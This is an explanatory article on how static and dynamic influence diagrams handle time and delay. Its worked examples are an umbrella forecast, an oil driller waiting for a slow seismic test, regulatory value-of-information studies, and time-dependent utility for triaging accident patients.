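# Time in influence diagrams: when actions and observations can be treated as instantaneous

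## How an influence diagram represents a decision, and where time enters

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a directed graph without cycles, together with the numbers needed to solve it. Its nodes are uncertain events, decisions and values, and analysts use it to find the decisions with the highest expected utility. Decision analysts in California developed influence diagrams in the 1970s, and they have since become a standard tool of decision analysis and artificial intelligence. In the ordinary, static version, the variables have no time index and the arrows have no duration, so a laboratory result that takes ten minutes looks the same as one that takes ten days. This is harmless in many problems, but in others it changes which decision is best.

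### An umbrella and a forecast

Suppose a woman is about to leave for work and has to choose whether to take an umbrella. She does not know whether it will rain, but she hears a weather forecast before she goes. Her problem has four nodes. Weather and Forecast are chance nodes, which stand for uncertain quantities and usually appear as ovals. Umbrella is a decision node, a rectangle, and stands for a choice. Satisfaction is a utility node, often a diamond, and stands for a contribution to her utility, the number that expresses how much she prefers one outcome to another. (Many authors say "value node" instead.)

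What an arrow means depends on the node it points to. The arrow from Weather to Forecast enters a chance node, so the probabilities of the forecasts depend on the weather. Arrows from Weather and Umbrella enter Satisfaction because her utility is a function of both. The arrow from Forecast to Umbrella is an information arc because it enters a decision node, which means she knows the forecast when she chooses. No arrow runs from Weather to Umbrella, so she chooses without knowing the weather itself. The paper *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* cautions that an information arc gives the decision maker the information without requiring her to use it.

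Now for some numbers. Let the chance of rain be 0.3, and let the forecast be right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. Her utility is 100 if the day is dry and she left the umbrella at home, 80 if it is dry and she carried it for nothing, 70 if it rains and she has it, and 0 if it rains and she does not. A policy is a rule that gives a choice for each possible state of the decision maker's information. She can hear one of two forecasts and has two options after each, so there are four policies. The expected utility of a policy is the average of the utilities it may lead to, with each weighted by its probability. If she takes the umbrella only after a forecast of rain, the sum has four terms:

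(0.3 × 0.8 × 70) + (0.7 × 0.2 × 80) + (0.3 × 0.2 × 0) + (0.7 × 0.8 × 100) = 16.8 + 11.2 + 0 + 56 = 84

The same sum for the other policies gives lower figures.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella only if the forecast is rain | 84 |
| Always take it | 77 |
| Never take it | 70 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 63 |

Without the information arc, she can only use policies that ignore the forecast, and the better of these has an expected utility of 77. The forecast is therefore worth 7 units to her. An information arc from Weather itself would let her carry the umbrella on exactly the wet days, for an expected utility of 91. That is 14 units more than with no information. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter calls this difference the value of clairvoyance. It is the most she should pay for any information about the weather.

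### What the form replaced

According to *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973, on a project for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to find out whether the agency should put more resources into intelligence there, which meant putting a value on information. Miller invented the graphical convention and Howard coined the name. Most later work treats a 1981 paper by Howard and Matheson, reprinted in the journal *Decision Analysis* in 2005, as the founding one.

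The older tool was the decision tree, which has a branch for every option and every outcome, in the order the decision maker meets them. Influence diagrams were meant to remove two drawbacks of trees. First, trees grow large. A problem with ten two-valued variables has 1,024 paths through its tree, but only ten nodes (plus one for utility) in its diagram. Second, a tree often needs probabilities that nobody has readily available. The woman with the umbrella hears the forecast first, so her tree must start with it. The analyst must then work out that the chance of a rainy forecast is 0.38 and that the chance of rain after such a forecast is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The diagram instead uses the chance of each forecast given the weather, which people tend to know. Howard and Matheson (2005), looking back on their invention, wrote that a single diagram had replaced "awkward manipulations"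 of two kinds of tree.

At first, analysts drew the diagram and then converted it into a decision tree to get the answer. Olmsted described a way to solve the diagram directly, and Shachter published the first algorithm in 1986. Both methods rely on arc reversal, which uses Bayes's rule to reverse an arrow between two chance nodes and so computes figures like the 0.38 and 0.63 above within the diagram. Bielza and colleagues report that influence diagrams spread slowly in medicine, where decision trees stayed dominant.

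### How the diagram fixes the order of events

*Influence Diagrams*, a short introduction to the subject, lists the rules for these diagrams as no loops, one value measure and no forgetting. The rules against loops and forgetting concern time.

A loop, or directed cycle, is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. If a cycle ran through a decision, the decision maker would have to know a consequence of her choice before she made it. Shachter gives the case of a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis, a brain infection, who must choose whether to accept a drug with serious side effects. Her recovery depends on the treatment, so an information arc from Recovery to the treatment decision would close a cycle. It would mean that she knew whether she would recover before she chose, which makes no sense. Cycles among chance nodes can describe real causes, since prices and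 quantities affect each other. Shachter avoids the cycle in such cases by writing the process out as a sequence of prices and quantities over time. The ban on cycles is therefore already a reason to represent time explicitly in some problems.

The diagram must also have one directed path that runs through all the decisions. Suppose the woman must also choose whether to look up the forecast. The diagram then has a decision node called Check, with an arrow to Forecast (which takes the value "not available" if she does not look), and the path from Check through Forecast to Umbrella puts the two decisions in sequence. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, call a diagram with such a path unambiguous. Traczyk (2003), in the short survey *The role of time in influence diagrams*, remarks that people often find this requirement unnecessary, because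 some decisions are independent of each other and could come in either order.

No-forgetting is the assumption that whatever was known or decided earlier is still known at every later decision. Shachter states it exactly. Number the decisions d₁, d₂ and so on in order of time, write Pa(dᵢ) for everything the decision maker knows at decision dᵢ, and write Wᵢ for the uncertain quantities she observes after the previous decision and before this one. Then, from the second decision on,

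Pa(dᵢ) = Pa(dᵢ₋₁) ∪ {dᵢ₋₁} ∪ Wᵢ

At each decision, the decision maker knows what she knew at the previous one, what she chose then, and whatever she has observed since. In the umbrella problem, with Check as d₁ and Umbrella as d₂, W₂ contains the forecast. The weather belongs to the last set, which contains what she observes only after all her decisions, if at all. Analysts usually omit the arrows that no-forgetting implies, to keep the diagram uncluttered. No-forgetting means she remembers perfectly, whether the earlier decision was a minute ago or ten years ago.

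These rules order the decisions completely but the chance nodes only partially. Two quantities in the same set Wᵢ have no order between them. Bielza and colleagues give the example of a hospital admission, after which it does not matter whether the cost of the stay or the complications come first.

Arrows between chance nodes need not follow the order of events in time. In the umbrella diagram, the arrow runs from Weather to Forecast, although the woman hears the forecast in the morning and any rain falls later. Its direction reflects how the analyst assessed the probabilities, and arc reversal can turn it round without changing the problem. Shachter notes, for a similar example about choosing a holiday, that a path from the weather to the decision does not imply that the decision maker will know the weather when she decides. Only an information arc directly from the weather to the decision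 would imply that.

### Order without duration

A static influence diagram treats actions and observations as instantaneous in that it contains no quantity for how long an action takes, how long after an event the decision maker learns of it, or how long a cause takes to produce its effect. If any of these intervals changes but the order of events, the probabilities and the utilities do not, the diagram and the best policy stay the same. An analyst can use a static diagram without believing that anything in the world happens instantaneously.

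In the umbrella problem, following the forecast has an expected utility of 84 whether the forecast comes at once or after the decision maker waits twenty minutes by the radio, provided that waiting does not lower her utility. If the wait makes her late and lowers her utility by 10, following the forecast has an expected utility of 74. Taking the umbrella and leaving at once has an expected utility of 77, so the duration of the wait changes the best decision.

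A static diagram can still represent this case. The analyst adds the decision Check and a separate utility node with the value −10 if the decision maker waits. Solving the diagram as before gives the right answer, without a time index on the variables. Shachter similarly counts delayed treatment among the drawbacks of a medical test, along with expense, pain and the risks of the procedure. If the length of the delay is uncertain, the analyst can represent it with a chance node. This method works as long as someone can specify in advance how the delay affects the outcome. It gets harder to apply when the situation keeps changing during the wait, or when the wait alters what the decision maker can still do or find out, because each such effect needs its own variables and arrows.

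A static influence diagram represents beliefs held at one moment about events that may lie months apart. Its probabilities are those the decision maker holds when she or her analyst builds it. Introductory texts sometimes say that the diagram shows a single moment. *Decision Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Marks (2004), calls influence diagrams "a snapshot of the decision environment at one point in time". This is true of the beliefs but not of the events. Howard and Matheson describe the diagram as displaying "both the sequential and informational structure of decisions", and a picture of one moment could have no sequential structure. Marks's own slides include a firm that will know how one stock market flotation went before it decides on another, and they later state that diagrams structure timing as well as influence.

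Broe and Jeppesen (2003), in *Influence Diagrams Involving Time*, a master's thesis from Aalborg University, draw the line between two aspects of time. The qualitative aspect is order, that is, which decisions and observations come before which. The quantitative aspect is time as a measured quantity, where the moment at which something happens can affect what happens. Their example is a Friday night out. If the football match starts at eight o'clock, going to the stadium to see it is no longer an option at ten. By their account influence diagrams represent only the qualitative aspect, and the same holds for decision trees and for valuation networks, another compact form. Going back to trees would therefore not help. (A related Aalborg report, *Influence Diagrams Involving Time*, agrees, but it rests on the same earlier analysis and is hardly independent evidence.)

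The thesis also identifies four things that a measured time can change: the utility of an outcome, the probability of an event, the options open at a decision, and the observations available at that decision. In the umbrella problem, leaving later could change all four. The woman could arrive late, walk through different weather, miss the last bus that would have kept her dry, and hear a more recent forecast. Of these effects, only the lateness is easy to represent with a single extra number.

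Working out a policy takes time too. *Representation of Deliberation and Execution Time in Influence Diagrams* (Agosta, 1995) concerns both the time spent deliberating and the time spent acting. The woman can deliberate the night before, decide what she will do after each possible forecast, and carry out the plan in the morning after hearing the forecast. The calculation need not follow the order of events. Shachter's procedure for finding which observations matter to which decision starts from the last decision and works back to the first. A static diagram does not show how long deliberation or execution takes. This omission is harmless if she plans in the evening, but it matters more if she is already at the door.

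### Three ways of bringing time in

Traczyk sorts the treatments of time in influence diagrams into three groups, according to how much of it the analyst makes explicit.

In the least explicit representation of time, the diagram has no stated periods, all its parameters are stable, and time appears only as the sequence of decisions. Traczyk calls two decisions incompatible when they lie on separate paths, and their order is then open. The order may still matter, because the earlier decision can partly satisfy the goal that both serve and so change what the later one should be. His rule for such cases is that the earlier decision and everything leading to it bear on the later one, on the condition that "delays can be neglected", which explicitly assumes that events are instantaneous.

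A dynamic influence diagram represents time more explicitly by repeating the whole diagram for each moment or period, such as a week. Each copy of the variables is a time slice, and time-lagged arcs lead from the variables in one slice to those in the next. An analyst can compare the same decision in different slices and pick the best moment for it.

Traczyk's remaining method attaches time to the nodes. He writes τ(x) for the time that a node x needs and τ(π) for the time that a whole path π needs. If two decisions lead to the same result at equal cost, the one with the shorter path is better. His example is a call centre that sells voice mail and can improve its performance by hiring staff or by introducing a new data-mining algorithm. When the improvement is urgent, the choice depends on how long recruitment and training take compared with preparing the software, a comparison that the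 static diagram of the same call centre has no means of making. Loss through delay can also go straight into the utility function, which then becomes a time-dependent utility. Traczyk gives a linear and an exponential form, with a and b as positive rates of loss:

u(d, t) = u(d, t₀) − at  or  u(d, t) = u(d, t₀)e^(−bt)

Here u(d, t₀) is the utility of decision d without delay and t is the length of the delay. Suppose the loss is linear, at half a unit per minute. The forecast is worth 7 units to the woman with the umbrella, so she should wait for it if it takes less than 14 minutes, and otherwise take the umbrella and go. The static diagram gives the right answer for any one length of wait once somebody has subtracted the loss, while the formula gives it for every length.

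Traczyk found no common method for choosing among these approaches and called for work to integrate them. The groups also overlap, since an analyst can use a time-dependent utility inside a time slice.

### Why analysts leave duration out

The static form has practical advantages, and they follow from what its inventors wanted it for.

An influence diagram needs fewer numbers when it represents the decision at a single time. The umbrella diagram needs seven: one for the chance of rain, two for the reliability of the forecast and four for the utilities. If the woman could leave at any of five times, and all seven numbers differed from one time to another, the analyst would need 35, plus more for how the weather at one time is related to the weather at the next. In most applications these numbers come from an expert's judgement, and each extra one takes interview time and adds a chance of error.

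The diagram also stays readable. Shachter reports that influence diagrams have proved effective for communicating with decision makers as well as with computers. A client can check four nodes and four arrows at a glance, but five copies with further arrows between them are much harder to check.

The most technical reason is the difficulty of solving the diagrams. Under no-forgetting, the information at a decision grows with every earlier observation. A woman who hears one forecast needs a rule with two entries, but if she hears five in succession and remembers them all, she needs a rule with 32. Measured time adds to the difficulty because, as Broe and Jeppesen found, problems with quantitative time combine asymmetry and continuous variables, each of which is awkward on its own.

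A problem is asymmetric when some options or observations exist only in some scenarios, as with the football match that is no longer an option at ten. Ordinary influence diagrams handle such problems poorly. Bielza and colleagues describe an electricity company that may test the components of an advanced reactor before deciding whether to build that reactor, a conventional one or neither. The decision tree has 21 scenarios. An ordinary influence diagram expands to 144 scenarios because it has to include dummy values, such as a result for a test that nobody ran. Every deadline or closing time in a model adds such asymmetries.

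Clock time is hard to represent because it is naturally continuous, and most of the methods that Broe and Jeppesen reviewed restrict how continuous variables may appear. One common restriction forbids an arrow from a continuous variable to a discrete one, which rules out even a simple model in which the exact time the forecast arrives affects whether the woman catches her bus. An analyst can avoid the restriction by dividing time into intervals, but the model then needs more numbers and larger tables.

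## An oil driller waiting for a test result

An oil driller holds a lease on some land and must decide whether to drill. He can first pay for a seismic test, which gives imperfect evidence of oil. The problem goes back to Raiffa (1968), and both Shachter and Bielza and colleagues use it to illustrate influence diagrams. In the usual version, the test has a price but no duration. *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (2013), for example, prices the test at $10,000 and finds that the best strategy is to test first, with an expected value of $22,500.

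### The problem without delay

The figures in this example are fictional and in thousands of dollars. The driller's utility is his profit. The probability of oil is 0.4. Drilling earns 130 if there is oil and loses 70 if there is not, and walking away earns nothing. The test costs 5. It is positive with probability 0.9 if there is oil and 0.2 if there is not.

The diagram has two decision nodes, Test and Drill, and two chance nodes, Oil and Report. Arrows run from Oil and Test to Report, and an information arc runs from Report to Drill. One utility node holds the test fee and another holds the profit from drilling.

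If he drills at once, his expected profit is

(0.4 × 130) − (0.6 × 70) = 52 − 42 = 10

If he tests first, he needs the probability of each report and the probability of oil given that report. A positive report has probability (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of oil after each report:

P(oil | positive) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75

P(oil | negative) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.077

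After a positive report, drilling is worth (0.75 × 130) − (0.25 × 70) = 80, so he drills. After a negative one it is worth about −54.6, so he walks away. Testing first is therefore worth

(0.48 × 80) + (0.52 × 0) − 5 = 38.4 − 5 = 33.4

This is far better than drilling at once. Before the fee, the report raises his expected profit from 10 to 38.4, so he should pay up to 28.4 for it. Analysts call this amount the expected value of sample information. The value of clairvoyance is the equivalent for a perfect test.

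### The same test with a slow laboratory

Now suppose the laboratory needs several months, and each month a rival takes over the lease with probability 0.3. Drilling at once removes this risk. If the driller waits and loses the lease, he earns nothing and has still paid for the test. Assume for now that the rival knows nothing about the oil.

The probability that he still has the lease after n months is 0.7ⁿ, so testing first is worth 38.4 × 0.7ⁿ − 5.

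| Months until the report | Probability he still has the lease | Value of testing first | Value of drilling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 21.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 13.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.343 | 8.2 | 10 |

At three months the best decision changes, although the order of events, the accuracy of the test and its price are all the same as before. To find the break-even point, write s for the probability that the lease survives the wait and set the two values equal:

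38.4s − 5 = 10, so s = 15 / 38.4 ≈ 0.39

At a loss rate of 0.3 a month, the lease reaches this probability after about 2.6 months. If the rate were 0.05 a month, it would take about 18 months. Whether a delay is long or short depends on how fast the situation changes. *Long-Horizon Investment with Delayed Information in a Mean-Reverting Market* (2026) similarly concludes that the cost of a delay to investors depends on its length relative to the time scale of the signal.

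The rock does not change during the wait, so the report is as accurate after three months as after one. Other observations become outdated during a wait, which is a loss separate from the delay itself. *Information Latency* (2026) shows that more recent information never lowers expected utility.

### Why the usual calculation overstates the value of information

The usual way to value an observation, as with the umbrella forecast, is to solve the diagram with and without the information arc and take the difference. *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams* (2013) applies this method to a driller who would like to know the state of the oil market. In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter (2013) points out that an analyst can make this calculation "without changing any of the distributions in the uncertainties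 and values". His algorithm uses this fact to value many observations from one solved model, without asking the expert any more questions.

A slow test does change the distributions, because a driller who waits for the report is less likely to have a lease than one who does not. Adding an information arc does not represent this. The calculation assumes that the report arrives before anything else happens, so its result is too high when waiting has a cost.

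Delay also undermines the familiar result that free information can never make a decision maker worse off. The argument, which Shachter gives in his chapter on model building, is that she can always ignore the information and choose as she would have without it. But the driller cannot wait for the report and still drill at once. If he waits three months and then drills regardless of the report, he has a 0.343 chance of a venture worth 10, for an expected value of 3.4. Even perfect information can leave him worse off. With a free, immediate test that showed for certain whether there was oil, the venture would be worth 52, because he would drill only if there was oil. If the test took five months, the venture would be worth 52 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 8.7, less than the 10 he could expect from drilling at once.

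Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, define the correction that is needed:

value of a delayed result = value of the same result without delay − cost of delay

For the driller's three-month test this is 28.4 − 25.2 = 3.2, which is less than the fee of 5. The correction can also reverse the ranking of two tests. Suppose a perfect test costs the same 5 but takes three months, while the ordinary one takes a month. The perfect test is better by 47 to 33.4 if the delays are ignored, but the ordinary test is better by 21.9 to 12.8 once they are included.

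### Delayed results in toxicology and medicine

Hagiwara and colleagues applied their framework to a hypothetical chemical that 350 million people are exposed to. A quick test costs $5,000 and takes one year. A slow test costs $5 million, takes five years and leaves much less uncertainty about how toxic the chemical is. The regulator weighs the cost of controls against deaths over 20 years. The values below are for the scenario with the least prior knowledge of toxicity, in millions of dollars, before subtracting the price of the test.

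| Test | Value without delay | Cost of delay | Value with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick (1 year) | 9,817 | 2,859 | 6,958 |
| Slow (5 years) | 11,272 | 13,536 | −2,263 |

Perfect information about toxicity was worth 11,618 if it came at once and −2,046 if it took five years. As with the driller, waiting postpones a useful action that doesn't require the result, which for this regulator is cutting exposure by 73%.

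The same paper considers a second regulator, who acts only on strong evidence that the risk exceeds a target. The slow test again had the lower value, 23,110 against 28,855, but a delayed result could never have a negative value because the regulator would do nothing without it. A driller whose permit required a test would be in the same position. The result would be worth 38.4 × 0.7ⁿ to him, which shrinks as the delay grows but stays above zero.

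The scenarios are illustrative, and the ranking depends on them, so it may not hold for real chemicals. When the first regulator began with better knowledge of the chemical, the slow test came out slightly ahead, at 701 against 646. The model also has no controls in force until the test is complete, so it overstates the loss from delay for a regulator who could impose provisional ones. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* deals with this possibility for new medical treatments. If adopting a treatment is reversible, a health service may do best to adopt it and run a trial at the same time, although the cost of reversal makes the trial less valuable. If adoption is irreversible, the service should wait for a trial only when the information is worth more than the trial's expected cost, including the loss to patients who go without the treatment meanwhile. Drilling is irreversible,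 so the driller also has to compare the value of the test's information with the expected cost of waiting for it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has since applied the framework to a real choice between methods. The EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024) found that an assessment based on a five-day animal study, which takes less than a year in all, was preferable in most scenarios to one based on a two-year rodent study, even though the shorter assessment was presumed to be more uncertain. This is weak corroboration, because the report shares several authors with the original framework. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a simpler measure, the cost per correct regulatory decision. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (Price, Hubbell and colleagues, 2021) found that making a test five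 times faster or cheaper could matter more than making it five times less uncertain. For complex decisions that turned on small differences in risk, uncertainty mattered about as much as time and cost.

Delay reduces the value of clinical trials in a different way. The treatment decision stays open, but patients who need treatment before the results arrive cannot benefit from them. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) shows that the usual formula subtracts only the patients in the trial from the number who could benefit. It should also subtract everyone treated outside the trial during recruitment, follow-up and analysis. This correction lowers the value of trials, so the best trial is smaller or no trial is worth running.

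### Putting the lease in the diagram

A defender of static influence diagrams can accept all of this and still deny that the diagrams are at fault. The driller's first diagram gave the wrong advice because it left out the lease, and an analyst can add a chance node, Lease, for whether he still has the lease when the report arrives. An arrow from Test to Lease makes the probability that he keeps it depend on his choice, with a value of 1 if he does not test and 0.343 if he orders the three-month test. An information arc from Lease to Drill means that he knows whether he can still drill when he decides, and an arrow from Lease to the profit node makes his profit depend on the lease. The ordinary solution method then gives the correct values, 8.2 for testing and 10 for drilling at once.

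The diagram also needs to rule out drilling on land he no longer leases. Bielza and colleagues handle a similar restriction in their reactor example, where the authorities will not license an advanced reactor after a bad test result. Their diagram keeps that option but gives it such a large negative utility that it is never the best choice.

The analyst can extend this repair by using the "canonical form" that Shachter recommends, in which each uncertain quantity that a decision affects becomes a fixed function of that decision and of other quantities the decision does not affect. Here the analyst would add a chance node for the month in which the rival will move. That month and the length of the test then determine Lease. The driller can now calculate what knowing the rival's plans would be worth. If he could learn in advance whether the rival will move within three months, he would test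 if the lease was safe and drill at once if it was not. His expected profit would be (0.343 × 33.4) + (0.657 × 10) ≈ 18, so the knowledge is worth about 8. Although the new node's values are dates, it is an ordinary chance node in a static diagram.

The rival may also know something about the oil. Suppose that over a one-month wait the lease survives with probability 0.55 if there is oil and 0.8 if there is none. The overall probability is still 0.7, but testing first is now worth 14.0 instead of 21.9, because the driller is more likely to lose the land when it has oil. An arrow from Oil to Lease represents this dependence. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) analyses a similar effect in programmes that help people at risk of eviction or of dropping out of school. Further observation improves the prediction for each person, but those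 at greatest risk are evicted or leave school first, and the people who remain are harder to rank. Waiting can therefore make the allocation of help worse, especially when risks are very unequal.

The defence therefore succeeds for a single known delay, and the error was the analyst's. The error is easy to make because the diagram looks complete without Lease. A program that values every possible observation by adding arcs will repeat it for each one. *Value of Information Case Study* (Paoli, 2023) cites the US National Research Council's judgement that timeliness is a "major and rarely acknowledged influence" on the quality of risk assessment.

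### When the delay is uncertain or chosen

Suppose the laboratory takes either one month or five, with equal probability. The probability that the lease survives is then the average of 0.7 and 0.168, or 0.434. This is above the break-even point of 0.39, so the driller should test first, which is worth 11.7. The early report raises the chance of survival more than the late one lowers it, because most of the risk to the lease falls in the first few months. An analyst who enters only the average delay of three months will wrongly advise drilling at once. A chance node for the length of the delay, with an arrow to Lease, avoids this error.

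The static diagram runs into difficulty when the driller can act during the wait. If he has no report after one month, he knows it will take four more. If he still has the lease, waiting is worth 38.4 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 9.2 and drilling without the report is worth 10, so he should drill without waiting for the test he has already paid for. With this policy, testing first is worth 11.9.

The repaired diagram cannot represent that policy, because its only drilling decision comes after the report. The analyst has to add an earlier drilling decision, with information arcs to show whether the report has arrived and whether the driller still holds the lease. If the report could arrive in any of twelve months, the diagram would need such a decision, with its own observations, for every month. It would still be an influence diagram, but it would in effect divide the problem into time slices.

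In *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, Jensen and Nielsen (2013) write that adding a "no test" value to the report, like the one for a forecast that nobody looked up, "works fine" for one test but scales badly with several. With delays, the lease would also depend on which tests the driller ordered and whether they ran side by side. Jensen and Nielsen also describe the unconstrained influence diagram, which leaves the order of the tests open. It assumes that a result becomes available once the decisions before it have been taken, and that the decision maker sees it immediately because "nothing can be gained by waiting". The diagram therefore leaves no interval in which the driller could act before the report came.

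An influence diagram can easily represent a delay that the driller chooses from a short list. If the laboratory offers the report in one month for 12 or in three months for 5, Test has three options, and the fast service is best, with a value of 14.9. Deciding repeatedly whether to wait for one more observation is harder to represent, since there may be no obvious last decision. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) proves that there is one under certain conditions. When each further observation requires a fixed amount of waiting and adds less than the one before, the decision maker can disregard all observations after a certain point without loss. In the paper's example that point comes after the eighth observation, so a diagram with eight observations would be enough.

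## Injured patients waiting for transport

After a serious accident, paramedics with several injured people and only one ambulance must decide whom to take first, usually without a trauma surgeon at the scene. The delay here comes before treatment, rather than before information arrives as in the oil driller's problem, and a patient's chances may fall with every minute. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013), first presented in 1997, describes an experimental system to help paramedics choose.

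### Putting the delay into the utility

The diagram is close to an ordinary static one. A chance node H represents the patient's condition, other chance nodes represent the signs and symptoms, and a decision node A represents the action. The only addition is t, the time the condition goes untreated, which enters the utility function u(A, H, t).

The alternative is to give the patient's state, the observations and the actions separate variables at each moment, as *Time-Critical Dynamic Decision Making* (Xiang and Poh, 2013) does for cardiac arrest. An expert must then supply the probability of each state given the state and treatment just before it. If blood loss has five levels and the model follows it every five minutes for an hour, with probabilities that differ from step to step, the expert must supply 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 probabilities for a single treatment. Horvitz and Seiver instead ask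 the expert how likely the patient is to survive if treatment begins after a given delay. A simple survival curve may need only two numbers for each condition.

This shortcut suits conditions that follow a well-known course, in which the first corrective actions largely decide the outcome and further observation between actions changes little. The expert also needs to know when to judge the outcome, which can be a fixed date or an event such as the patient becoming stable. Each curve also depends on the care assumed during the wait, so an expert who expects a paramedic to give fluids throughout will draw a different curve from one who expects no care.

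Survival is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish full recovery from severe disability. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) measure utility more fully in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, first presented in 1991. They ask a person to compare treatment at time t with a gamble that either restores his earlier life at once or kills him painlessly. The probability of death at which he is indifferent measures how bad treatment at time t is. If that probability is 0.1 for immediate treatment and 0.3 for treatment after 30 minutes, the loss from the delay is 0.2, or 200,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). This is about 111 micromorts for each second of delay. The paper also includes the linear and exponential formulas in Traczyk's survey, with a separate rate of loss for each combination of action and condition.

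### From Shuttle engines to patients

The method grew out of Vista, a project that began in 1991 to help flight engineers at NASA Mission Control monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. If a fault appears while an engine is firing, the engineers must decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing can destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early can force it to ditch in the ocean. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (2013) justify a single delay variable by arguing that, in many such emergencies, further information is irrelevant or comes too late.

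*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, by Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, describes the first prototype, which showed the engineers two lists of possible faults. One ranked the faults by probability. The other weighted each probability by the relative loss from a delay in dealing with that fault, so an unlikely fault could come first if it did its damage quickly. Horvitz and Seiver applied this weighting to injured patients and also adopted the practice of asking experts directly for u(A, H, t).

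Vista's record gives only modest support to time-dependent utility. Horvitz and Barry report that the project assessed such utilities and that its second version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. But *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes that version's utility weights as flight controllers' judgements of the right response to each fault in a given type of engine firing, and does not list delay as a factor.

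### The expected cost of delayed action

The central measure is the expected cost of delayed action, or ECDA. It is the best expected utility of acting now minus the best expected utility of acting at time t:

ECDA(t) = maxₐ Σⱼ P(Hⱼ | E) u(A, Hⱼ, t₀) − maxₐ Σⱼ P(Hⱼ | E) u(A, Hⱼ, t)

Here t₀ is the present, E is the evidence so far, P(Hⱼ | E) is the probability of condition Hⱼ given that evidence, and maxₐ means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. The formula includes maxₐ twice because the best action may change with the delay.

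Horvitz and Rutledge describe a patient with either a life-threatening breathing problem, which requires dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction that usually resolves with minor treatment. Suppose the probability of the severe problem is 0.3, ventilation has utility 0.9 if the problem is severe and 0.8 if it is minor, and minor treatment has utility 0.3 if the problem is severe and 1.0 if it is minor. Ventilating now has an expected utility of (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.83, compared with 0.79 for minor treatment. If a delay lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, the expected utility of ventilation falls to 0.74, so minor treatment is better. The ECDA is the best expected utility now minus the best after the delay, or 0.83 − 0.79 = 0.04. The delay also raises the probability of the severe problem above which ventilation is the better choice from 0.25 to 0.4.

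At the accident scene, a Bayesian network (a diagram of chance nodes only) computes the probabilities from signs that a paramedic can check. Horvitz and Seiver show its output for an unconscious motorcyclist. His most likely condition is a severe permanent brain injury, whose outcome seldom depends on the speed of treatment. He may still benefit from immediate transport, because there is a 0.1 probability of bleeding inside the skull, for which speed matters a great deal. A rule that considered only the most likely diagnosis would give him no priority.

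Another patient may still have a stronger claim to the ambulance. Suppose there are two patients, and whoever goes second waits an extra 30 minutes. The figures are invented, and utility is the probability of survival.

| Patient | Possible condition | Probability | Survival if treated now | Survival after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent brain injury | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Bleeding inside the skull | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
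| 1 | Stable injury | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Internal bleeding | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Minor injury | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For Patient 1, immediate treatment gives a survival probability of 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.33, and treatment after 30 minutes gives 0.16 + 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.28. For Patient 2, the probabilities are 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 and 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85. The delay lowers the survival probability by 0.05 for Patient 1 and by 0.10 for Patient 2, so the ambulance should take Patient 2 first, although Patient 1 is far worse off. This order gives 1.23 expected survivors, and the reverse order gives 1.18. If the probability of bleeding in Patient 1 rose above 0.2 and the probability of permanent injury fell by the same amount, he should go first.

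The order also depends on the length of each trip. Suppose that losses build up at a steady rate and that the ambulance could deliver Patient 1 and return in 10 minutes, while a trip with Patient 2 still took 30 minutes. Patient 2 would lose about 0.03 if Patient 1 went first, and Patient 1 would lose 0.05 if Patient 2 went first, so Patient 1 should now go first. Paramedics therefore have to compare whole transport plans instead of ranking patients once by the loss from a standard delay. Horvitz and Seiver propose using the measure this way when there are several vehicles and hospitals.

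### How losses build up

The loss from a delay also depends on how it builds up over time. *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (Horvitz, 1990), a dissertation on how long a computer should reason before acting, distinguishes urgency, deadlines and uncertain deadlines. Under urgency, the loss grows with the delay. With a deadline, there is no loss until a certain moment, when the whole loss occurs at once. An uncertain deadline is one whose moment is known only as a probability distribution. These patterns can be combined, as when a loss grows slowly until a deadline makes further action worthless.

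The driller faced an uncertain deadline, because the rival could take the lease in any month. An uncertain deadline can have the same expected loss as urgency. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next hour, the expected loss rises in a straight line over that hour. The difference between them matters only if somebody can find out during the wait whether the deadline has passed or is about to.

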